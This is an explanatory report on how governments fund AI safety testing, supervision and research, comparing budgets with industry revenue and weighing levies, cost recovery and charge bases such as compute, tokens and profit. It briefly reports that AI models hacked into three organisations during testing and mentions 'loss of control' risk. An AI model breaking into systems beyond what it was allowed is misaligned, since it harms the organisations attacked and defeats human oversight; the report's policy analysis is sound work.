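# Funding public AI safety work in proportion to the size of the AI industry: proposals and precedents

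## How governments pay for AI safety work today

Public AI safety work is what governments do to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. They supervise the companies that build AI models, test the models and fund research into making them safer. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the European Commission's list of such harms, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and "loss of control", meaning an AI system that acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop. Britain and the United States each founded a public institute for AI safety work in 2023, and the European Union followed with its AI Office in January 2024.

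Almost all government funding for AI safety work comes from general public budgets. A legislature or finance ministry sets the amount, usually one year at a time, without tying it to the size of the AI industry, so the industry can double while the funding stays the same. A few laws and a larger number of proposals would change this, either by charging AI companies for the work or by setting the public budget as a share of something that grows with the industry. Their effect would depend on what the work costs now and who pays for it.

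### What the money buys

The European Union has gone furthest in supervising AI companies, which means holding them to rules. Its AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and to demand information from their makers. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine or the loss of the European market. The AI Office uses these powers on the Commission's behalf. Companies must document certain information, officials can interview company staff during an investigation, and employees can report illegal conduct through a confidential channel. Most of the money pays for lawyers, technologists and administrators, whom the office needs for as long as there are companies to supervise.

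Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models before and after their release. Companies give it early access voluntarily. Its testers check, for instance, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards against misuse withstand attacks.

The best public breakdown of what such testing costs is for the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre. It put building tests and standards at $24.6 million a year, running the tests and tracking the state of the technology at $13.7 million, sharing the results and working on international standards at $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government at $3.5 million. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside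 contracts and computing brought the total to as much as $84 million.

Salaries dominate that budget. IFP estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and overheads, and that computing would cost only 8 per cent as much as staff and their overheads. Staff make up so much of the cost because testing takes a lot of human attention. A model's performance depends on the software around it, so testers have to try several arrangements to find out what it can do. Then they read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to find out whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the question was faulty. IFP also assumed that a test, once built, can run for many years without a major update. That looks optimistic, because the paper was prompted by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities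 had just caught the federal government largely unprepared.

Research funding pays for work on unsolved problems. The biggest is alignment, or getting an AI system to behave as its makers intend. AISI's own staff work on it, and AISI also funds outside researchers through more than £15 million in grants. It also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that had reached over £27 million by the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Budgets seldom separate research from testing, since the same people often do both.

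### Taxes, appropriations, levies and fees

A government can pay for any of this in several ways, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows.

A tax is a compulsory payment for which the payer gets nothing specific in return. The sales tax on a pair of shoes, for example, goes into the treasury and may help fund a hospital or a tank. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body from the treasury, usually one year at a time.

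A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in one industry, and its proceeds go to a stated purpose. British holiday companies, for example, pay £2.50 for each customer on a package trip by air into a fund that brings travellers home when a company collapses. A user fee is narrower because it pays for one particular service from a public body and is charged only to people who request that service, such as passport applicants.

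An earmark is a legal rule that money from a given source may be spent only on a given purpose. American drivers pay a federal tax on petrol, and the law reserves nearly all of the revenue for roads and public transport. (In Washington, "earmark" more often means a local project that a legislator favours.) Without an earmark, a finance minister can easily spend the money from a levy on something else once it reaches the treasury.

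Governments pay for public AI safety work through appropriations. AISI, CAISI and the AI Office do not charge AI companies for testing or supervision, although New York State has passed a law for an AI office that developers will pay for. Companies' other contributions are voluntary. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British laboratory for biological threats. These gifts are large, but companies choose the amount and purpose and can stop giving at any time. That makes such gifts a poor main source of funding for a body whose job includes finding fault with the same companies' products.

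### Britain

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began with £100 million and now has a budget of £66 million per financial year, the largest among the public testing institutes described here. It has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which are shared with other researchers and are not part of its budget.

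In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million. The Treasury announced this as a total, whereas it gave the funding for studying AI's effect on jobs, in the same package, as £10 million per year. The effect on AISI's yearly budget therefore depends on how many years the £120 million covers. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year and bring the yearly budget to £106 million; over five years, it would add £24 million a year.

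At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Within three months the British government had found the £120 million. The appropriation rose quickly because ministers were alarmed. No rule linked it to the industry, and none will protect it when ministers' attention moves elsewhere.

### The United States

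CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The budget documents use the name CAISI.

For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows spending bills, the agreement lawmakers reached in January 2026 set aside "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI work and, within that, "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore lawfully have spent less than $10 million on the centre. IFP puts the money available nearer $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

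Several larger budgets have been proposed for CAISI, but Congress has not yet appropriated the money. The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), though IFP puts the request at $27 million. In June a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending. Congress must still appropriate the money each year, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

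That exchange shows how little basis legislatures have for setting such a budget. The amounts under discussion ranged from $20 million to $100 million, within one party and for the same centre, and the committee postponed the decision.

The slow budget process makes things worse. Officials start drafting a US agency's budget more than a year before the money arrives. In June 2026, the administration was already working on the fiscal 2028 budget while Congress was still marking up the one for 2027. The 2027 request predates Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, yet it is meant to cover CAISI's work until September 2027, and Congress has not passed it. Temporary funding, which normally keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's level, runs out on 11 December 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as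 still unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for CAISI.

CAISI must also compete for money with the rest of its parent agency, NIST. NIST's total budget rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 figure went to local projects that members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million. For 2027, the administration asked to cut the whole agency to $854 million while more than doubling CAISI's funding. Under an appropriation, extra money for AI testing may come out of another laboratory's budget, whereas a levy would bring in money from outside.

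By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Some critics feared that findings might now be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring more money. Both views assume that whoever controls the budget has some influence over the work, and changing who pays would only shift that problem to a different funder.

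### The European Union and a smaller institute

Unlike the other bodies, the AI Office is a supervisor with legal powers over AI companies. By the middle of 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to the European Parliament. On 31 July, two days before the Office's full powers took effect, the Commission announced another 38 staff.

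That may still be too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* judges the office badly under-resourced for its mandate. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. If all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people.

The office is funded from the EU's general budget, and the amount is harder to establish than its headcount. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million (about $55 million), compared with AISI's original £100 million. The figure is best read as a starting sum rather than a yearly budget. The article is mainly about recruitment, where money is only part of the problem. At least two of the office's staff had left for AISI, whose founders had freed it from much of the usual civil-service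 procedure. The American bill would also restrict hiring, since it caps the number of "critical technical experts" at CAISI, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift that cap. If a public body cannot hire faster, a larger budget will not speed up its work much, whatever formula sets the amount.

Most other countries' institutes are far smaller. Canada launched its own in November 2024 with C$50 million from the federal budget over five years, or C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. That is less than a tenth of AISI's annual £66 million. Headlines tend to use the five-year total, which makes Canada's funding look like about two fifths of AISI's.

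### Set beside the industry

These bodies most closely examine the models of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In an October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue scales up the sales of a recent month or quarter to a full year, so for companies growing this fast it is well above their revenue over the previous twelve months.

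Investment is larger still. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, which adds up to around half a trillion dollars. Much of it goes on data centres and chips for AI, though Amazon's figure also covers things like warehouses.

The regular yearly budgets of the British and American institutes are the safest public figures to use for a ratio. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is $88.6 million, and CAISI's $10 million brings the total to $98.6 million. That is just under ten cents for every $100 of the two companies' annualised sales, which total $100 billion, and about two cents for every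 $100 of the half-trillion dollars of capital spending.

More generous counting raises the figure, but not by much:

| Public money counted | Total | Per $100 of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation alone | $10.0 million | 1 cent |
| With AISI's regular budget | $98.6 million | 10 cents |
| With the EU AI Office's starting sum, as if it recurred every year | $153.6 million | 15 cents |
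| With all of AISI's new £120 million, as if spent in a single year | $314.6 million | 31 cents |

The last row is certainly too high, and it still comes to less than a third of one per cent.

The ratio omits several things that would raise it. The totals exclude spending by intelligence agencies and defence ministries on secret studies of AI threats, the other $45 million or more that Congress set aside for AI at NIST, public research grants to universities, and computing that AISI uses but does not pay for from its own budget. They also exclude companies' own spending on safety. This is not public money, but a company that tests its models thoroughly may leave less for a government to do.

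Other corrections would lower the ratio. The revenue figure covers only two companies and excludes Google, Meta and every Chinese developer, so it understates the size of the industry. Some of the public money also pays for things other than safety. The administration's request for CAISI lists the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among its aims.

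A small ratio does not show that governments spend too little, either. Ten cents per $100 might be ample if a few hundred good testers can do the job, and how much spending would be justified is a separate question. The ratio compares public funding with the size of the industry, but nothing connects the two. The industry's size depends on customers' decisions and has grown faster than most forecasters expected, while public funding depends on a committee that put off choosing between $20 million and $100 million. Should public funding follow the industry's size, and if so, by what rule?

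## Formulas that tie a budget to an industry, and what they measure

Three similar rules could link safety funding to the size of the AI industry, but only two of them would increase the funding as the industry grows.

Under a fixed-rate levy, the law sets a percentage and officials apply it to a charge base, meaning whatever quantity they measure to work out the bill, such as revenue:

*budget = rate × charge base*

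If revenue doubles, the budget doubles too, and nobody has to vote on it.

Cost recovery starts from the other end. The government decides what the office will spend and then divides the bill among the firms. Each pays a pro rata share:

*firm's payment = budget × (its charge base ÷ the sum of all firms' charge bases)*

If every firm doubles in size, each firm's share of the cost stays the same, and so does its bill. Cost recovery moves the cost from taxpayers to firms, but the office gets more money only when someone agrees to raise its budget.

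A spending-share rule reserves a set fraction of research spending for safety:

*safety money = fraction × research spending*

That money grows with research, but in the best-known proposals AI companies keep it and spend it on their own safety teams, so it doesn't pay for public inspectors.

A fixed-rate levy determines both how much the office gets and who pays. Cost recovery determines only who pays, and a spending-share rule mainly determines how much the office gets. Governments can combine these approaches. For instance, a legislature could set the office's budget at 0.1 per cent of the industry's revenue and fund it from income tax.

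### One office and three companies

This hypothetical example has three companies and an office that costs $50 million a year. Company A is a profitable conglomerate with $300 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from AI. It accounts for 30 per cent of the three companies' training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train models. Company B has $60 billion in revenue, all from AI, runs at a loss and accounts for 40 per cent of the training compute. Company C has $40 billion in revenue, all from AI, also runs at a loss and accounts for the other 30 per cent.

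Under cost recovery, their bills in millions of dollars depend on the charge base:

| Charge base | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| AI revenue | 8.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Training compute | 15.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Profit | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

The office receives $50 million in every row, but A pays six times as much when the formula is based on profit as when it is based on AI revenue. A's lobbyists would therefore argue for AI revenue, while lobbyists for B and C would argue for profit.

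If a levy of 0.1 per cent on total revenue replaced cost recovery, A would pay $300 million, B $60 million and C $40 million. The total of $400 million is eight times what the office costs. If all three companies doubled their revenue, the levy would raise $800 million, whether or not the office had more work to do. The same 0.1 per cent on AI revenue alone would raise only $120 million, so a levy's rate can't be judged without knowing what revenue it applies to.

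Cost recovery also gives the office a steadier income than a levy does, but it makes the firms' bills less predictable. Suppose B's revenue doubles to $120 billion while the other firms' revenue stays the same. Cost recovery by total revenue would cut A's bill from $37.5 million to $32.6 million, because A would account for a smaller share of the industry's revenue. Under the levy, A would still pay $300 million, while B's bill would rise from $60 million to $120 million. If C went bankrupt instead, cost recovery would make A and B cover C's $5 million, whereas the levy would leave the office $40 million short.

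### Caps, floors, thresholds and minimum charges

Most real charges come with limits, and the same limit can have very different effects under different formulas.

A cap sets the most that one firm can pay. Suppose no firm may pay more than 40 per cent of the office's budget. Under cost recovery by total revenue, A's bill falls from $37.5 million to $20 million. B and C must pay the other $30 million, so B's bill rises from $7.5 million to $18 million and C's from $5 million to $12 million. Under a levy, a cap reduces the office's income instead. With a limit of $100 million per firm, the 0.1 per cent levy raises $200 million rather than $400 million. When revenue doubles, B reaches the limit as well and the total rises only to $280 million. Once every firm has reached its cap, the levy no longer grows with the industry. A cap can also depend on a firm's profit, as in the European Union's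 fee on large online platforms.

A floor guarantees the office a minimum budget. A levy of 0.0125 per cent would raise $50 million from the three companies. If their revenue fell by 40 per cent, the levy would raise $30 million, and the treasury would have to add $20 million to meet a floor of $50 million.

A threshold exempts small firms. If only companies with more than $50 billion in revenue pay the 0.1 per cent levy, C owes nothing today but would owe about $50 million as soon as its revenue passed the threshold. Companies therefore have good reason to stay just below it or to split in two. The law can remove the jump by charging only the revenue above $50 billion. A would then pay $250 million, B $10 million and C nothing.

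A minimum charge makes every firm contribute something. If the office split its costs among firms according to profit but charged each at least $1 million, B and C would pay $1 million each and A would pay $48 million.

### Reserving a share of research spending

If B spent $30 billion a year on research, a 20 per cent safety share would be $6 billion, or 120 times the invented office's whole budget. The sums are large because the rule applies to companies' research spending rather than to a small fraction of their sales.

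*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes two well-known formulas for setting aside resources for AI safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Only the second formula would grow with the industry, because OpenAI's pledge was a share of the computing power it already had and would not have increased with later purchases.

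Such rules are hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, and a cloud company can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but it is harder to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some projects involve both. A company could meet much of a 20 per cent rule by relabelling existing projects.

The source of the computing power for extra safety work also matters. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing among customers, safety research and capability research. Taking computing from customers leaves new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking it from capability research is the smaller sacrifice once that research uses more than 64 per cent of the company's computing. According to Anthropic's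 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that the company is above that threshold. A rule that reserves a share of the research budget for safety would draw on capability research, whereas one that reserves a share of all computing would let the company take it from customers.

A second model, from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of what a share might achieve. It assumes three racing companies that each give 5 per cent of their computing to safety and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 25 per cent at all three cuts the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the companies' joint interest, cuts it to 4.1 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 per cent comes from a scenario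 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The safety share also has a weak effect partly because Gan assumes that five times as much safety computing makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. If extra money sped up safety research more than this, a spending share would reduce the risk further.

### What a charge can cover

A government that prefers a levy or cost recovery has to choose what to base the charge on. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies, automation and wealth.

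Many of these formulas don't count two kinds of AI use. The first is the use of open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files so that anyone can run them without paying the developer. The second is in-house use, in which a company runs a model for its own purposes, such as research on the next model, and sells nothing. In-house use matters for safety because a company may use its most advanced model internally for months before any customer sees it.

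| Charge base | Who has the figures | Covers open-weight models? | Covers in-house use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Company and its auditors | Only if the developer sells something else | Only through later sales |
| AI revenue | Company, using its own definition of AI | Only paid services built on them | No |
| Profit | Company and tax authority | Only if the developer is profitable | Only if it raises profits |
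| Training compute | Developer and cloud company | Yes, when the developer trains them | Training, but not later use |
| Tokens sold | Seller and cloud company | Only when someone sells access | No |
| Electricity | Electricity supplier | Yes, in data centres | Yes |
| Users | Company | Not after people download them | Hardly, since staff are few |
| Market value | Investors | Only through the developer's value | Only if investors expect it to pay |

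### Revenue

Total revenue is the easiest base to check, because auditors already check it. It can also grow very fast. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A 0.1 per cent levy would have raised $17 million from that quarter, compared with $1.4 million a year earlier. Such growth will not continue for ever, and Nolan (2026) found in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it was already slowing. If officials based the levy on the previous year's accounts, the money would also arrive late.

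Even revenue depends on accounting choices. Anthropic sells many of its models through cloud platforms such as Amazon's, which keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the platforms' share as a cost. American accounting rules also allow a company to count only what it keeps. In 2025, cloud platforms handled $2.16 billion of sales, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and took roughly $351 million in fees, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026). Counting only what it kept would have reduced Anthropic's reported revenue by about 8 per cent. A law that charges companies in proportion to revenue therefore has to specify the accounting method, or two companies with identical sales may owe different amounts.

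The bigger objection to using total revenue is that a conglomerate pays for business unrelated to AI. Company A pays three quarters of the office's costs although it earns only a sixth of the AI revenue. It could lower its payment by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, unless the law counted the whole corporate group's revenue.

Charging only AI revenue removes that unfairness, but someone has to decide what counts as AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a search engine whose results indirectly provide data for training AI models. Someone would have to decide whether the electricity behind those results and the advertising revenue are AI-related. Companies would describe as much of their business as possible as unrelated to AI.

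The formula determines who loses from such relabelling. If A reclassified half its AI revenue under cost recovery, its bill would fall from $8.3 million to $4.5 million, and B and C would pay the difference, giving them good reason to complain to the regulator. Under a 0.1 per cent levy, the same relabelling would cost the office $10 million and B and C nothing, so the office would have to detect it without their help.

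Faivre and Cen suggest that any firm marketing a product as AI should have to pay as an AI firm. This rule would be cheap to administer and might discourage exaggerated advertising, but a firm could pay less by changing its marketing. They also mention requiring firms to keep AI work in a separate subsidiary, which would give auditors more evidence to check.

### Profit and market value

A formula based on profit would charge only companies that can afford to pay, but the companies that most concern a safety office often make no profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

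Profit can also disappear while revenue grows, as it did at Anthropic. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had spent $5 billion on short-term computing, so a charge on quarterly profit would have dropped to zero just as Anthropic was buying more of the computing power it uses to build stronger models.

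Profitable companies, too, can shrink this base by claiming deductions and by shifting profits to affiliates in low-tax countries, which is easier for software companies than for manufacturers. Ramzanali gives effective federal tax rates of 7.9 per cent for Alphabet and 1.4 per cent for Amazon, compared with an official rate of 21 per cent. A separate safety charge could use a stricter definition of profit, but then the tax authority would have to enforce two definitions.

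A charge based on market value would apply even to companies that lose money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, although Anthropic had made a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025. A charge of 0.01 per cent on the two companies' combined value would have raised $182 million.

A levy based on company value would be an erratic source of income. Stock markets price a listed company every day, but investors value a private company only when it raises money or sells shares. The value can jump between funding rounds and fall when interest rates rise, without any change in what the company's models can do. Most of a conglomerate's value may come from businesses other than AI. A company short of cash could pay in shares, but someone would have to sell them before a safety office could use the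 money for salaries. A government that kept the shares would gain a stake in the industry's success.

### Computing power and electricity

Training compute is a closer measure of what concerns a safety office, because more compute generally makes models more capable. A charge based on compute would also cover developers that give their models away. Laws already use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but it is a rough guide, because better methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less compute and therefore a smaller charge.

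A charge on computing power could eventually raise more than AI safety work could plausibly need. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak evidence that a further slowdown may have begun. If a fixed charge per unit of new computing power raised $50 million in its first year, 2.5-fold annual growth would bring that to $781 million in the fourth year and $4.9 billion in the sixth. The computing power behind the leading language models has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. A legislature could lower the charge per unit every year, but that would bring back the annual negotiation that the formula was meant to replace.

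The law could instead charge companies a percentage of what they spend on computing, so that cheaper chips would reduce the levy. Even that spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

Measuring the industry's chips is easier than measuring what any one company does with them. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and uses customs records to trace where chips go. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, so a government could collect most of the money from a few firms in one country. Epoch AI also finds that the leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI computing, so a charge on all of it would fall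 mostly on other users, including many that do not train dangerous models. To charge training alone, the government would need records from developers or from the cloud companies that host them.

Companies could also train their models abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that if the law charged only purchases of cloud computing, large firms could avoid the charge by building their own data centres. The law could prevent this by charging for every unit of computing, whether bought or not. Faivre and Cen also warn that a charge on all training might discourage the many small companies that train an existing model a little more for their own purposes, which sometimes makes it work better for them.

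Electricity is simpler to meter, and the supplier has the readings. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a charge covers training, customer service and in-house research, but also film streaming and company email, unless someone can separate the electricity used for AI from the rest. A company could also keep some of its use off the supplier's meter by moving computing to another state or generating its own power.

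Electricity use is a rather slow-growing measure of AI. Faivre and Cen cite a projection that data centres' consumption will double between 2024 and 2030, or about 12 per cent a year. The largest sites are growing much faster. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power can grow faster still, because chips are also doing more with each unit of power. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

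### Users and tokens

A count of users suits harms that spread with a product's popularity, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but it poorly suits rarer and larger dangers. A model that ten people in a laboratory use to design viruses would add only ten to the count. The figures also come from the companies, which don't always know how many people are behind their accounts. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, the law must specify whether the bank's customers count as the bank's users or the other company's. And because the world has only about eight billion people, the count will level off even if each person uses AI more every year.

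Usage itself has no such ceiling. Companies that sell AI often charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and some American bills would tax tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) give the most detailed design for such a tax in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They want to replace the tax revenue governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs, but a government could spend the same money on safety.

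Under the proposed token tax, the seller would pay the government a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so moving a data centre would not reduce the tax. Sellers below a certain revenue would be exempt, as would sales to businesses that use AI to make something else, since the tax covers only final consumption. Rates would vary between families of models and between languages, because models split text into tokens differently and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

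A seller might report fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for checking, in up to three steps:

1. The cloud company compares the seller's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that does not settle the matter, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway.
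3. If the standard amount does not work either, the developer must show outside auditors how the model produced its output.

They concede that nobody has yet made the checks in steps 1 and 2 reliable, so for now every disputed bill would ultimately require inspecting the model. Developers are likely to resist such inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, because an inspector can start with the invoices, as for any sales tax. Token counts matter much more for a fixed charge per token, and Irwin and colleagues do not always distinguish the two. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing operations, because if a company halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens, the tax on operations halves but the token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token,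 but a percentage of the bill falls whenever prices fall. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Cloud companies are also a questionable choice of inspector, because Google and others develop AI models themselves. Irwin and colleagues say the same duties should apply when one firm is both developer and cloud company, which means that firm would check its own tax return.

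The tax would also miss a lot of AI use. Two customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* Customers of that size are presumably businesses, and much of what they buy would be exempt. In-house use would be exempt too, because nothing is sold. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, Epoch AI estimates. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no seller or cloud company to report the use. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem, for which an international register of advanced chips might be a start.

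To meet the objection that the tax would hold back innovation, they suggest delaying it until AI brings transformative economic growth. That may be sensible if the tax is meant to replace lost income tax revenue, but an office that is supposed to test models before they transform the economy would get its money too late. Foreign governments might also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, which is why Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries introduce a token tax together.

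### Whether dearer computing makes firms more careful

A charge on computing raises the cost of AI companies' safety work as well as their capability work, so a charge meant to fund public safety work could change how much safety work the companies do themselves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this effect.

In the model, companies race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its performance divided by the total performance of all the racers. Its safety determines how likely it is to avoid causing a disaster that would hurt everyone. Two formulas connect these results to the computing that goes in:

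*performance = B × (computing for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

"Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. *A* and *B* stand for how efficiently a company turns computing into safety and performance. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) show how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing. The exponent θ (theta) shows how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. If θ is 0, it is no harder, while if θ is 1, doubling a model's performance halves the safety a company gets from the same safety work.

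Each company then chooses the amounts that serve it best, given the price of computing, the prize for winning, the cost of a disaster and what its rivals do. When the companies are identical, dearer computing makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

*θ > α ÷ β*

Companies buy less computing when it costs more. They then do less safety work, which makes disaster more likely, but they also build weaker models, which are easier to make safe. The condition holds when the benefit of weaker models outweighs the loss of safety work.

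Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is a θ of 1. Each company starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a charge raises the price enough to make it halve its computing for both purposes. The chance then rises to 85 per cent if θ is 2, but falls to 77 per cent if θ is 0.5.

Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how performance grows with computing far more than how safety does. They also checked their claims numerically for many combinations of values instead of proving them, and they left out companies that enter the race or give up. The condition is most useful as a reminder that a charge on computing could make companies either more or less careful.

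In Jensen and colleagues' model, when safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is better to give cheap computing to the leader than to a company that is behind, because closer competition tempts both to cut corners. A threshold that exempts smaller developers could create the same pressure, since it also makes computing relatively cheap for companies that are behind, although the model covers subsidies, not exemptions.

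These effects would probably be tiny at the rates needed to pay for a safety office. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it alone paid for the $50 million office, its computing would cost about 0.1 per cent more. The condition matters for charges heavy enough to slow the industry.

Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, gives only weak support to changing prices alone and prefers payments that depend on behaviour, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit. This discount would reward safety directly, whatever the value of θ. But if a fixed-rate levy funded the auditors from the same charge, they would lose income whenever a company passed.

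## New York's assessment on AI developers and the European Union's platform fee

Two laws make technology companies pay for their own supervision. New York will charge the developers of the largest AI models from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has charged the biggest online platforms every year since 2023. Both charges are set to cover the cost of supervision, so neither grows automatically with the industry.

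### Who pays in New York, and for what

A company owes money under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators amended in March 2026, if it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million, so a conglomerate can't avoid paying by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about nine times that threshold.

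The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research by universities. It could cover a foreign developer of an open-weight model if a New York company runs the model on the company's own servers, though collecting the money might be difficult.

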